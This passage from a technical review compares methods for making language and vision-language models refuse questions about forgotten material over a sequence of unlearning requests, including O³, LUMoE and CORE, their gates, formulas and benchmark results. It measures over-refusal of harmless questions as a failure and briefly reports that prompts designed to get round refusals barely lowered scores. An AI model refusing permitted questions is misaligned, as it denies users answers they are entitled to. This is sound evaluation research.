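In Belieni and colleagues' two-weight example, a later request undid an earlier one because both changes were active for every question. To avoid this, the developer can leave the original model unchanged, train a separate adapter for each forget request, and use a gate to switch on each adapter only for questions its request covers. Training a new adapter doesn't change the existing ones. A question covered by the first request therefore passes through the same weights after the hundredth request as after the first, so later training can't overwrite the refusal.

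The argument holds for the weights, but unlearning now depends on the gate, which has to decide whether a forget request covers each question. If the gate misses a covered question, the original model answers it using what it knew before unlearning. O³, for text-only models, and LUMoE, for vision-language models, both use a gate over a sequence of requests, but only LUMoE gives every request its own adapter.

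### O³: one adapter and many detectors

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024) presented O³ in *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. To save computation, they train a single low-rank adapter for all requests, starting each time from the weights learned for the previous request. On *TOFU*, the adapter learns to give refusals such as "I'm not certain about that". In their main tests, on science questions and intent classification, it learns to give a randomly chosen option instead, so only the *TOFU* results concern a model trained to refuse.

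For an input $h$, the adapter adds $ABh$ to a layer's output, so the columns of $A$ are the directions in which it can change that output. To keep requests apart, O³ adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss $L_{\text{CE}}$ for request $t$:

$$L=L_{\text{CE}}+0.1\,\lVert (A^{t-1})^{\top}A^{t}\rVert^2.$$

The penalty is the sum of the squared dot products between the old columns and the new ones. If the old column is $(1,0)$, a new column of $(0.6,\,0.8)$ adds 0.36 to the penalty before weighting and $(0,1)$ adds nothing, so training pushes new columns toward directions that the previous request did not use.

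The formula compares each request only with the one before it, so a fifth request could reuse the first one's directions. It is also unclear what preserves the old refusals, since the penalty pushes the shared matrix away from the directions they relied on. Removing the penalty made the results worse, though not always in the expected way. After four science requests, accuracy on the forget questions rose from 9.3% to 15.3%. On intent classification, forgetting hardly changed, but accuracy on the retain set fell from 97.0% to 21.8%.

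### How O³ scores a question

Each request has its own detector, built by adding an adapter to a smaller text model called RoBERTa-large. The detector trains only on forget questions. The training program masks 15% of the fragments in each question, while a slowly changing copy of the detector processes the full text. At every layer $l$, the program compares masked question $i$ with each full question $j$ in the batch and converts the similarities into probabilities $\Delta(i,l,j)$. The contrastive entropy loss is

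$$L_{\text{CEL}}=-\sum_i\sum_l\sum_j \Delta(i,l,j)\,\log\Delta(i,l,j).$$

Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. With three questions in the batch, probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 add 0.83 to the loss, while 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 add only 0.11. Lowering the loss should draw each masked question towards its own original and away from the others. A second loss trains the detector to predict the masked fragments, so that it keeps its general language ability.

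O³ gives a new question one score per layer, which combines two measurements. The first is the question's distance from the average forget question, adjusted for how widely the forget questions vary in each direction (the Mahalanobis distance). The second is its similarity to the closest forget question, which matters if the forget questions don't form one cluster. A one-class support vector machine has already fitted a sphere around the forget questions' scores, and O³ calculates the new question's distance $d$ from the sphere's surface.

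This distance sets the adapter's strength. Let $P$ be the cumulative distribution of the forget questions' own distances and $d_0$ its midpoint. With $\sigma$ the same squeezing function as in ALKN, the weight is

$$w=\sigma\big(10\,[1-\max(p,p')+\min(p,p')]\big),\qquad p=P(d),\quad p'=P(2d_0-d).$$

A typical forget question has $d=d_0$, so $p$ and $p'$ are both 0.5 and the weight $w$ is almost exactly 1. O³ uses the largest weight across all the requests' detectors, and each adapted layer computes $Wh+w\,ABh$.

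As printed, the formula gives a weight $w$ of 0.5 for a question far outside the sphere, because $p$ is 1 and $p'$ is 0, which makes the bracket zero. The adapter would therefore run at half strength even on unrelated questions. Gao and colleagues write that a low weight should detach the adapter, and the model's almost unchanged general scores suggest that their implementation does something like this.

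Given one random question about the sciences to be forgotten and one random general question, the detectors ranked the two correctly at least 99.4% of the time. That rate fell to between 92.5% and 97.8% when they had to distinguish questions about the invented authors to be forgotten from questions about other invented authors. Replacing the graded weight with a simple on/off switch raised the model's accuracy on held-out questions about the forgotten sciences from 14.0% to 42.2%.

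### O³'s results over a sequence

The main *TOFU* test used a Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters and three requests, covering 1%, 5% and 10% of the invented authors. Unlike the comparison methods, O³ had no retain data. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. SOGD and SOPO are versions of gradient difference and PO that use a different optimiser.

| Method | Forget questions, request 1 | Forget questions, request 2 | Forget questions, request 3 | Retain questions, after request 3 | Real authors, after request 3 |
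|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.0 | 87.3 | 85.3 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 75.0 | 17.6 | 17.1 | 19.0 | 0.0 |
| SOGD | 43.7 | 22.8 | 17.4 | 82.3 | 77.0 |
| SOPO | 25.6 | 34.1 | 34.5 | 80.2 | 86.7 |
| O³ | 12.5 | 15.8 | 15.5 | 84.9 | 88.8 |

A reply counts as correct if a text encoder measures its meaning as closer to the true answer than to several false ones. The collapsed gradient-ascent model scored 17% to 19% on questions about fictitious authors, so O³'s 15.5% is about what replies without relevant content would get. The measure does not distinguish a refusal from a made-up answer. There is also only one forget score for each step, so the results do not show whether request 1's refusals survived request 3.

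When the researchers split the 5% set into five requests of two authors each, accuracy on forget questions rose only from 13.0% to 17.0% with O³, but from 24.4% to 54.2% with SOPO. Accuracy on retain questions stayed near 85% with O³ and fell from 84.2% to 75.2% with SOPO. In a sequence of ten requests, accuracy on held-out forget questions with PO rose from 25.7% after the first request to 62.9% after the ninth.

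Ungated PO thus refused less as tasks were added, whereas in MLUBench it refused more with every task. Training on retain questions may explain the difference. These had the same form as the forget questions, and Yoon and colleagues found that questions of the same form can bring back suppressed answers.

The paper is less clear about cumulative damage to general ability. Gao and colleagues write that after four science requests, PO and SOPO had lost a cumulative 20% on the general question set CommonsenseQA and 30% on another, OpenbookQA. But in their results for the same sequence, PO scores 75.8% and 77.6% on these sets. Those scores are only about three percentage points below those of O³, which they describe as nearly equal to the original model. The smaller loss implied by these scores looks more reliable.

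O³ did poorly at forgetting in the intent-classification test. The model still classified 50.5% of the forget examples correctly after the second request and 40.6% after the third. O³'s forget score on Llama-3-8B also fell over the 300 requests in *FIT to Forget*. Nobody has established whether the shared adapter or the detectors caused that decline.

### LUMoE: one adapter per task

For each MLUBench task, Li and colleagues start from the original model and use PO to train a separate adapter on refusals such as "I don't have any information on that matter." They don't change the adapter afterwards.

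The gate is GLM-4V-Plus, a commercial vision-language model. It first picks a class from a prompt containing the picture, the question and the names of MLUBench's nine classes. It then picks the entity the question concerns from a second prompt listing the entities in that class. It may reply "None" to either prompt. A program then looks up the entity's name in each task's list of forgotten entities.

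If a user sends a photograph of the Eiffel Tower and asks where it is, the gate should choose "Buildings" and then "Eiffel Tower". That name is on Task B's list, so the program merges Task B's adapter into a copy of the model, and the copy refuses to answer. If the photograph shows a rose, the name is not on any list, so the original model answers.

The original model also answers when the gate is uncertain, in which case the gate replies "None". This fallback protects harmless questions, but a developer might prefer the model to refuse when the gate is uncertain about a request for weapon-making instructions. The prompts also make the gate's task easier than it would be in practice, because they supply a short list of possible answers. Most pictures that people send to a deployed model would show something that isn't on any list.

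On LLaVA-7B, LUMoE had a forget quality (the rejection score) of 1.00 and a utility of 0.93 on Task A after each of the four tasks. The scores for the other tasks didn't change either. This is because the original model and Task A's adapter stay fixed, Li and colleagues set the gate to its least random mode, and later tasks only add new names to new lists. The same question therefore leads to the same name, adapter and reply, so mean refusal forgetting is zero by design and the experiment only tests how high the scores are.

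The design depends on its gate, GLM-4V-Plus, staying the same. If the vendor updates or withdraws the model, routing could change for every request at once, and refusals could disappear without any new forget request.

### Other orders, wordings and gates

Changing the order of the tasks is a weak test of LUMoE, because each adapter starts from the original model. With Task C first, forget quality was between 0.95 and 0.97 and utility between 0.88 and 0.94. Dividing the benchmark into five tasks gave similar results. Task A's forget quality was 0.97 in the reordered test and 1.00 in the main test, which suggests that differences of 0.02 or 0.03 mean little.

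A better test is to reword the questions in ways the adapters had not trained on, and Li and colleagues tried four such rewordings. Forget quality was at least 0.95 in 15 of the 16 combinations of task and wording, and 0.80 in the other, a rewording of Task D's questions. Prompts designed to get round refusals lowered the score by at most 0.05.

Replacing the gate had larger effects. All the results in this table use LLaVA-7B.

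| Gate | Forget A | Forget B | Forget C | Forget D | Utility A | Utility B | Utility C | Utility D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4V-Plus | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Gemini | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
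| Qwen3-VL-4B | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

With GPT-4o as the gate, forget quality on Task C was 0.81 instead of 0.99. GPT-4o did worst on Tasks C and D, which contain all the people in the benchmark. It may have declined to identify real people from photographs, which would have sent questions about them to the original model, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

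The two small Qwen models, which a developer could run without a commercial service, did as well as GLM-4V-Plus on three tasks but cut utility on Task B to 0.64 and 0.73. Task B's retain set consists of cartoons, and its forget set also includes cartoons, such as *Dragon Ball* and *Tom and Jerry*. If a small gate misclassified *Naruto* as *Dragon Ball*, it would switch on the refusal adapter for a question the model should answer.

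Li and colleagues report average routing accuracies of 97.1% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 98% for the 8-billion-parameter model, and conclude that strong open models can work well as gates. But the errors were concentrated, which the averages don't show. With eight equal-sized groups of questions, one forget and one retain group for each task, 24 extra errors per 100 questions in one group would lower the average by only three points. Users asking about cartoons would notice the failure despite the high average.

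A gate can also sit inside the model. *A General Framework to Enhance Fine-tuning-based LLM Unlearning* (2025) describes GRUN, a method that trains gates together with the unlearning. The survey *SoK* (2025) describes each gate as a small regression model whose output, between 0 and 1, scales the change to a layer's representation. When GRUN used gradient difference, two of its three gates averaged 0.99 and 1.00 on the target data and 0.08 and 0.05 on the retain data, even without a loss that specifically trained them to tell the two apart. With NPO and no such loss, every gate stayed open for both kinds of data. These tests did not measure whether the gates kept working over a sequence of requests.

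### Multiplying the error rates

For a forget question to get a refusal, the gate must catch it and the adapter must then refuse. Suppose that the gate catches 97% of forget questions and the adapter refuses 98% of those. Ignoring the few questions that the original model would refuse anyway, the share refused is

$$0.97\times0.98=0.9506,$$

or about 95%. Out of 1,000 forget questions, the gate misses 30, and the adapter answers about 19 of the remaining 970. Even a perfect adapter could not raise the total above 97%.

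The 95% refusal rate for the first request's questions holds after any number of later requests, as long as the gate works equally well. If a longer list of requests reduces the share of those questions that the gate catches to 90%, the refusal rate falls by almost seven percentage points, to 88.2%, even though the adapter hasn't changed.

The gate's false alarms may affect more people. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 questions concern forgotten material. If the gate catches 95 of them and wrongly sends 0.5% of the other questions to an adapter that refuses everything, the model correctly refuses 95 questions and wrongly refuses about 500 harmless ones. MLUBench's forget and retain sets are similar in size, so it does little to reflect this imbalance. LUMoE's results on general benchmarks are more reassuring, as the largest drop on LLaVA-7B was from 41.25% to 40.75% on TruthfulQA.

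### Overlapping requests

An example in MLUBench shows how overlap could lower the gate's 97%. Task C requires the model to forget Leonardo DiCaprio but to keep answering questions about *Inception*, and every film has a question about its main actors. A gate that correctly identifies the film sends this question to the original model, which can then name DiCaprio. The benchmark counts that answer as correct, but if the question also counted as a forget question about DiCaprio, the gate would have missed it. The same problem arises with Christian Bale and *The Dark Knight*.

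Li and colleagues partly address this problem, since LUMoE can merge all the adapters that match a question. They also argue that a developer could define narrower requests, such as forgetting the director of *Star Wars* but not its actors. They call this a straightforward extension but did not test it, and the gate is currently prompted for only one entity. To catch DiCaprio in a question about a film, the gate would have to account for who might appear in the answer as well as what the picture shows.

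Tests may make isolation look better than it is. *Is Our Benchmark Enough?* (2026) analyses MLLM-CL, a benchmark in which multimodal models learn new tasks in sequence. The tasks are so easy to tell apart that the benchmark mainly rewards learning each one in isolation, so the paper calls for overlapping tasks and several task orders. MLUBench does vary the order, but a gate may be able to separate its classes, such as animals and buildings, just as easily.

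### Longer lists

LUMoE's second prompt contains at most 30 names, the number of people in MLUBench. A list of 30,000 people would be much harder to search with a prompt and would include people who share a name or look alike. If the gate confuses two people on the lists, the model will probably still refuse, though perhaps for the wrong reason, but it won't refuse if the gate confuses a forgotten person with someone on no list.

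With O³, a longer list mainly increases the risk of false alarms on harmless questions. The method uses the largest weight from any detector, so adding a detector cannot lower the weight for an old forget question, but it does add another chance of a false alarm. If each detector wrongly reacts to 1% of harmless questions, and their errors are independent, ten detectors will affect about 10% of those questions and a hundred about 63%. In practice the errors would probably overlap, so the share would rise more slowly.

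LUMoE's longest test had five tasks. *CURaTE* uses a method that checks prompts without changing the model, and tests it over ten stages. *CURaTE* acknowledges that there could be thousands or millions of real requests, and that its test does not show how well the method would perform at that scale.

### A gate that still recognises the subject

LUMoE's gate can switch on the right adapter only if it recognises the person or thing that the model with the adapters is supposed to forget. Someone who asks for deletion may object that the developer still keeps their name and sends users' photographs to another company's model to check whether that person appears in them.

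Li and colleagues reply that the lists take up almost no storage or computation because they contain only names, and that requests should be explicit because extending them automatically could erase valuable knowledge. These are good answers about resource use and the scope of requests, but they don't address the privacy objection, although the lists are more like a marketing company's suppression list than a replay buffer.

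This kind of gate is also harder to use for private individuals. GLM-4V-Plus can recognise the people in MLUBench because they are famous, but it is unlikely to recognise someone like Alice. The developer would have to give it a reference photograph or build a face-matching system, and so would keep more data about Alice in order to make the model forget her. The gate is better suited to films, companies and public figures.

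O³ trains its detectors on the forget questions, so it does not need a second model that already knows the subject. However, its similarity comparison requires the developer to keep numerical features of those questions. Gao and colleagues also expect RoBERTa to struggle with long or complex inputs, for example when a user wants the model to forget one topic from a chat history. They propose using the original language model as the detector, which would rely even more directly on knowledge the model still has.

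### Storage and speed

A LUMoE adapter takes about 11 minutes to train on a server with A100 processors and occupies about 170 megabytes. A thousand adapters would need 170 gigabytes, roughly twelve times the size of a 7-billion-parameter model at the usual precision. Looking up a question takes about two seconds and merging an adapter takes about four more, so the delay may become a problem for users before storage becomes a problem.

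Li and colleagues respond that one adapter can cover many entities, so there may be far fewer adapters than requests. They accept that handling a million requests is an open problem. Grouping requests works well if the developer can wait. One adapter a month would add only about two gigabytes a year, regardless of the number of requests. But if a request arrives after its group's adapter is finished, the developer must either train another adapter or change the existing one. Changing the existing adapter puts the earlier refusals in that group at risk again.

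O³ grows more slowly because its requests share the adapter and the underlying detector model. The shared adapter takes up 39 megabytes and the detection system 1,450, together 11.6% of the language model's size. Gao and colleagues measured 5.6% more computation per input than for a model without detectors. Every input passes through every request's detector, so computation increases with the number of requests even if the detectors run in parallel.

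LUMoE may not need a separate adapter for each request. When Li and colleagues merged the adapters for five tasks, forget quality was 1.00 on all of them, slightly better than with the individual adapters. They suggest that the adapters do not interfere because they all learn the same behaviour, refusal. If so, a developer could keep one general refusal adapter and use the gate to control when it is applied, but could no longer give each request its own reason for refusal. Li and colleagues did not measure utility in the merging test, so it is unknown how often the merged adapter would refuse harmless questions that the gate sent to it by mistake.

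Other researchers merge the adapters to remove the gate. *Orthogonal Subspace Projection for Continual Machine Unlearning via SVD-Based LoRA* (2026) treats the gate as a bottleneck in deployment. It trains the adapters in perpendicular directions so that the developer can add them all permanently to the model's weights. *A Model Merging Approach for Continual MLLM Unlearning* (2026) also combines one adapter per request. To check whether the adapters' effects are separate, it leaves out one request's adapter and tests the merged model on that request. If the effects were separate, most of the original answers should return. The paper instead describes dependencies between requests and designs its merging method around them.

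Removing the gate eliminates the delay and the list of names to search. But every adapter then affects every question, so the developer can no longer guarantee that later requests will leave earlier refusals unchanged.

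## A shared pool of refusal experts chosen by concept

If every forget request has its own adapter, the developer must store more adapters each month, and two requests about similar material share nothing. Another design uses a fixed pool of small modules, called experts, and a router that picks a few for each question. Requests about making grenades and making knives could then use the same experts, while a request about recognising tarantulas would use different ones. This design comes from mixture-of-experts models, which send each input through only some of their parts.

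Keeping experts separate can also make a model less accurate. In *Beyond Disjoint Tasks*, Xu, Su and colleagues note that real tasks for vision-language models often share visual concepts, phrasing and even training examples. Methods with one expert per task and fixed routing can send similar inputs to different experts, which degrades performance. Their work is about learning new tasks, not refusals, but forget requests can overlap in the same way.

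Sharing experts removes the guarantee, which separate adapters gave, that a new request leaves earlier refusals unchanged. If the tenth request trains an expert that the first request also uses, the first request's refusals can change. A shared pool therefore needs a rule that keeps unrelated requests from using the same experts. CORE, the vision-language method that Jin and colleagues presented at CVPR 2026, decides which requests are related by comparing the concepts in them.

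### Turning a request into concepts

Each forget request in CORE consists of categories, such as classifying pictures of bison or explaining how to make grenades. For each category, the developer gives ChatGPT one randomly chosen picture with its instruction, and ChatGPT writes 20 short descriptions of what the picture shows and 20 of what the user wants. The descriptions include "Massive brown body with hump" and "Identify the main subject" for bison, and "Spherical body, curved lever handle" and "Steps for producing harmful product" for grenades. The 140 categories in the CORE test produce 5,600 descriptions.

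Two concept modules per category then score how well a new question fits these descriptions, one for the picture and one for the instruction. Each module is a single linear layer. Existing encoders supply the training targets: EVA-CLIP measures how similar the picture is to each visual description, and MPNet, a text encoder, does the same for the instruction. If $E$ is the list of scores and $\hat E$ the list of targets, the modules minimise

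$$L_{\text{con}}=-\,\text{sim}(E_{\text{img}},\hat E_{\text{img}})-\text{sim}(E_{\text{txt}},\hat E_{\text{txt}}),$$

summed over the training examples. Here sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction, 0 for unrelated lists and −1 for opposite ones.

Many descriptions fit more than one category. "Identify the main subject" suits a bison, a tank or a tarantula equally well, so a question about one of them raises scores for all three. CORE adds a concept modulator to reduce this confusion. The modulator is another linear layer, which takes all the scores and learns to predict the forget category. It gives each category $k$ a weight $m_k$ and multiplies that category's scores $e_k$ by it:

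$$\bar e_k=m_k\,e_k.$$

Suppose a picture of a tank scores 1.4 for a gun on the deck and 0.5 for a bison's strong legs. Multiplying by weights of 0.9 for tanks and 0.05 for bison changes these scores to 1.26 and 0.025. Jin and colleagues considered keeping only the scores of the most likely category, but the router needs the differences between strong and weak scores to distinguish relevant concepts from irrelevant ones.

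### Choosing two refusers

The pool contains 20 refusers. Each starts as a copy of the model's pretrained connection module $P$. The router takes the reweighted scores and selects two refusers for each question. If $x$ is the image feature, $V_j$ a refuser and $\alpha_j$ its weight, the refusers together add

$$\Delta P(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{20}\alpha_j\,V_j(x)$$

to the usual $P(x)$, where only two of the weights are above zero. The language model receives the altered picture information together with the user's instruction. Its own weights stay fixed, so the refusers can produce a refusal only by changing what it receives about the picture.

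CORE trains the refusers and the router on the new request's refusals in the ordinary way, with an additional loss that controls sharing. This loss first measures the relevance of each earlier task $t'$ to the current task $t$. With $\bar E$ for a task's average reweighted scores, the relevance is

$$r^{t'}=\sigma\Big(\text{sim}\big(\bar E^{t}_{\text{img}},\bar E^{t'}_{\text{img}}\big)\cdot\text{sim}\big(\bar E^{t}_{\text{txt}},\bar E^{t'}_{\text{txt}}\big)\Big),$$

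where $\sigma$ is the same squeezing function as in ALKN and O³. The routing loss then compares the router's current choices $F^t$ with the choices $F^{t'}$ that it recorded for each earlier task:

$$L_{\text{ref}}=\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}\left[r^{t'}\,\ell_+(F^t,F^{t'})+(1-r^{t'})\,\ell_-(F^t,F^{t'})\right],$$

$$\ell_\pm(F^t,F^{t'})=-\log\frac{\exp\big(\pm\,\text{sim}(F^t,F^{t'})/\tau\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{t-1}\exp\big(\pm\,\text{sim}(F^t,F^{s})/\tau\big)}.$$

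The constant $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences. Lowering $\ell_+$ makes the current choices more like those for task $t'$ than those for the other earlier tasks, and lowering $\ell_-$ does the opposite. If the first and third tasks are about weapons and the second is about classifying animals, the loss should steer the third task towards the first task's refusers and away from the second's. The loss has no effect on the second task in a sequence, because with only one earlier task both fractions equal 1 and their logarithms are zero.

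Without this loss, the router sends most questions to a few refusers, and later requests overwrite what those refusers learnt. When Jin and colleagues removed the loss and plotted how often each refuser acted, they found this concentration. With the loss, each type of harm and each classification task had a distinct pattern of refuser use.

MVP, an earlier method by two of the same researchers, had a similar weakness. *Instruction-Grounded Visual Projectors for Continual Learning of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Jin, Chang and Kim, 2025) used MVP to teach a model new tasks with a pool of 20 connection modules, two of them active at a time. In a simplified version, removing the loss that spreads work across the pool cut final accuracy on the classification tasks from 85.9% to 3.3%.

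### Prototypes in place of stored examples

The concept modules, the modulator and the router are also trained on one task after another, so they can forget too. If the router stops recognising a question covered by the first unlearning request, it may send the question to the wrong refusers even though the right ones still work.

CORE tries to prevent this by storing summaries of image and text features, called prototypes. It trains the concept modules and the modulator on these prototypes alongside each new task's data. It also passes each prototype through the current concept modules and trains the router to repeat the choice recorded when CORE first learnt that task. Training on prototypes is a compressed form of replay. MVP similarly draws artificial examples from the mean and covariance of each task's features.

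The prototypes do not rehearse the refusals, so a later task can still change the refusers that an earlier one used. Sharing refusers among related tasks should limit the damage, since a second task about weapons, for example, trains a refusal similar to the first. Yu, Zhuge and colleagues protect experts more strictly in MoEAdapter, described below, by freezing the most-used ones after each task.

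### Two questions about a tank

Jin and colleagues report the highest and lowest concept scores for the two tank questions described earlier. For the question about the main subject, the picture's highest scores are 1.62 for "Reinforced plating along lower hull" and 1.43 for "Mounted gun on top deck". The instruction scores 3.53 for "Recognize the type of object". Descriptions from other categories, including one about loose skin forming facial folds, score below zero. The modulator should favour the category for classifying tanks, and the router should choose refusers trained on classification requests. The model replies that it cannot determine a class label.

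The question about how to make the tank comes with a different picture, and the highest-scoring description of its instruction is "Steps to assemble hazardous product". The tank's visual scores are high in both cases, so the instruction determines which reason the refusal gives.

Suppose the user shows the first picture and asks the model to describe its atmosphere in one sentence. Jin and colleagues use this instruction in their retain set, so the model should answer. The visual modules still respond to the plating and the gun. The modulator can choose only among forget categories, because it was trained without a "none of these" option, and the router still selects two refusers. CORE uses no retain set, so those refusers have trained only on questions the model should refuse. At full strength, they would probably cause another refusal.

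To prevent this, CORE adjusts their strength for each question. The language model receives

$$P(x)+\beta\,\Delta P(x),$$

where $\beta$ is the highest relevance between the question and any earlier task. CORE calculates it with the same formula as $r$, using the question's own scores in place of the current task's average. Because the formula multiplies the two similarities, a matching picture is not enough on its own. If the question about the tank's class has similarities of 0.9 for the picture and 0.8 for the instruction, the product is 0.72. If the question about atmosphere has 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.09. The refusers should then act strongly on the first question and hardly at all on the second.

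### The narrow range of the relevance formula

The formula as printed does not achieve this. The sigmoid $\sigma$ gets close to 0 or 1 only when its input is a large negative or positive number. Here the input is a product of two cosine similarities, which always lies between −1 and 1, so the result lies between $\sigma(-1)\approx0.27$ and $\sigma(1)\approx0.73$. The refusers would run at 67% strength on the tank question that the model should refuse, 52% on the harmless one, and 50% on a completely unrelated question.

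Real differences might be smaller still, because CORE compares each question with the average for a whole task. If the modulator separates categories perfectly and every category's scores are equally large, a question matches only one of the $n$ categories in the average, so its cosine similarity with that average is $1/\sqrt n$. A classification task has 20 categories, so the similarities for picture and instruction are each about 0.22. Their product is 0.05, which gives a $\beta$ of 0.51. For the question-answering tasks, which have five categories each, $\beta$ is 0.55. The formula would barely distinguish a perfectly matched forget question from an unrelated one.

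It also treats two mismatches as a match. If a question's picture and instruction each have a similarity of −0.5 to a task, the product of the two similarities is 0.25, the same as if both were 0.5.

The routing loss has the same problem. Suppose one of two earlier tasks matches the current task perfectly ($r=0.73$) and the other is unrelated ($r=0.5$). The loss is lowest when the matching task's share in the $\ell_+$ fraction is about 0.62 and the unrelated task's is 0.38. With relevance scores of 1 and 0, the shares would move towards 1 and 0.

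Jin and colleagues state that $\beta$ ranges from 0 to 1, but neither their paper nor its supplement gives a scaling factor that would produce that range. They base the calibration on MVP, whose paper also applies an unscaled sigmoid to cosine similarities and gives the range as 0 to 1. The CORE code may rescale the product before applying the sigmoid. For example, $\sigma(10\,(z-0.5))$ would turn products of 0.72 and 0.09 into strengths of 0.90 and 0.02. The language model may also be very sensitive to small changes in $\beta$. Either way, a developer reproducing CORE from the paper would have to find suitable constants, and the choice would affect how many refusals the model missed and how many harmless questions it refused.

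### MoEAdapter

Jin and colleagues compared CORE with O³, whose detectors control the strength of one shared adapter, and with another routed method, MoEAdapter. Yu, Zhuge and colleagues (2024) designed MoEAdapter in *Boosting Continual Learning of Vision-Language Models via Mixture-of-Experts Adapters* to teach new classification tasks to CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. MoEAdapter has 22 low-rank adapters as experts and a separate router for each task, and two of the experts act on each input.

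To choose a router, MoEAdapter trains a small network for each task to compress and reconstruct that task's image features. Each network reconstructs features from its own task more accurately, so the method uses the router of the task with the smallest error, or the original CLIP model if every error exceeds a threshold.

The separate routers mattered more than the number of experts. In Yu and colleagues' sequence of eleven tasks, 22 experts with one router reached a final average accuracy of 66.2%, while two experts with eleven routers reached 77.9%. Using 22 experts with eleven routers reached 82.0%, and freezing the most-used experts after each task raised this to 85.0%. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a single threshold will cause errors as the number of tasks grows.

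MoEAdapter's task selector uses only the picture. This suits image classification but not a refusal test in which the same picture of a tank can be paired with a question the model should refuse or one it should answer. For their earlier comparison with MVP, Jin, Chang and Kim kept MoEAdapter's routing scheme and used connection modules as its experts. If the version in the CORE test also chose routers from pictures alone, that could explain many of its wrong reasons and unnecessary refusals.

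### Results after sixteen tasks

The table gives percentages for the three routed methods on the 16-task test, both as averages over the steps and after the last task.

| Model and method | CRR, average | CRR, final | Refusal gap, final | Answer rate, average | Answer rate, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, MoEAdapter | 66.3 | 52.8 | 32.0 | 54.3 | 54.3 |
| Vicuna, O³ | 82.6 | 73.0 | 9.0 | 81.9 | 81.8 |
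| Vicuna, CORE | 90.9 | 90.7 | 3.7 | 85.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama-2, MoEAdapter | 45.2 | 50.2 | 47.8 | 28.5 | 28.1 |
| Llama-2, O³ | 75.0 | 76.7 | 7.7 | 75.7 | 66.7 |
| Llama-2, CORE | 85.2 | 84.5 | 7.0 | 84.3 | 84.4 |

On Vicuna, CORE's final CRR was almost the same as its average, while O³ finished almost ten points below its average and MoEAdapter more than thirteen. At the end of the sequence, CORE refused 94% of the forget questions. MoEAdapter refused 85%, but more than a third of those refusals gave the wrong reason. O³ usually gave the right reason when it refused, but it refused only 82%, compared with its average of 89%.

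CORE also led on Llama-2, but the pattern over time was different. O³'s final CRR was slightly above its average, so the totals show no loss of fitting refusals, although its answer rate ended nine points below its average. MoEAdapter refused 98% of the forget questions and about 72% of the retain questions, which suggests that it refused almost regardless of the request. CORE answered slightly more of the retain questions than the unmodified model did, so its over-refusal showed no net increase. On Vicuna, CORE refused 12% of these harmless questions, all of which the unmodified model had answered.

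CORE also preserved general ability best. Its final specificity, the share of the original model's benchmark performance that remained, was 96.5% on Vicuna and 97.3% on Llama-2. O³ kept 92.9% and 79.8%, and MoEAdapter kept 94.5% and 86.5%. Jin and colleagues repeated the Vicuna test with the tasks in a different random order and found similar patterns.

A steady combined score is good evidence that most early refusals lasted, but it can hide the fact that the model has stopped refusing questions covered by a small unlearning request. If every category contributes equally many questions, two of the twelve question-answering tasks make up only 7% of the total. The model could have lost every correct refusal on both tasks and still reached a CRR of 90.7% if it correctly refused about 97.6% of the other questions. Jin and colleagues plot the combined score after each step but do not track the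 tasks separately.

### What each part contributes

Jin and colleagues also removed CORE's main parts one at a time. The table shows final percentages on Vicuna.

| Version | CRR | Refusal gap | Answer rate | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 86.2 | 9.4 | 92.9 | 97.8 |
| Without the modulator | 71.1 | 15.4 | 86.8 | 92.5 |
| Without the routing rule | 29.6 | 58.0 | 90.5 | 94.7 |
| Without calibration | 85.4 | 6.4 | 7.7 | 36.6 |

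Without the routing rule, the model still refused almost 88% of the forget questions, but two thirds of those refusals gave the wrong reason. Its CRR averaged 54.5% over the sequence and ended at 29.6%, so the problem worsened as requests accumulated. This is the study's clearest evidence for keeping unrelated requests apart, since the versions with and without the rule had the same pool of 20 refusers and the same prototypes.

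Removing calibration hardly affected refusals of forgotten material, but the model then answered fewer than one in twelve harmless questions and lost almost two thirds of its benchmark performance. CORE's refusers therefore do not separate harmless questions from forgotten material by themselves, and almost all the protection against over-refusal comes from $\beta$, whose printed formula has a narrow range.

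MVP depended much less on its own calibration. Removing it lowered final accuracy on the classification tasks only from 85.9% to 85.5%, but accuracy fell more on tasks the model had not yet learnt. Its experts had learnt to give useful answers, so leaving them on did less harm than leaving on experts trained only to refuse.

In this comparison, the complete version of CORE has a final CRR of 86.2% and an answer rate of 92.9%, compared with 90.7% and 88.0% in the main test on Vicuna. Jin and colleagues do not explain the difference. If it comes from ordinary variation between runs, gaps of four or five points in this test may mean little. Removing the routing rule or calibration has a far larger effect than that, and CORE's final CRR lead over O³ on Vicuna is also far larger, at almost 18 points. Its lead of about eight points on Llama-2 is less secure.

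### How far a shared pool can grow

CORE had 20 refusers for only 16 tasks, so each task could have had its own, and the test does not show that a fixed pool can serve an ever-growing list of requests. Two active refusers also allow 190 different pairs, so the pool could easily have kept requests separate. Using several hundred tasks or a much smaller pool would test sharing better. MVP offers a hint from ordinary learning, where performance suffered badly with one or two experts but improved with three or more.

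Other parts of CORE do grow, since each new category adds 40 descriptions, two concept modules, another modulator output and new prototypes. A thousand categories would need 40,000 descriptions, and the modulator would have to distinguish all thousand. These parts are much smaller than an adapter, and training was fast, averaging about 5 minutes per task for the concept modules and modulator and 15 for the refusers and router.

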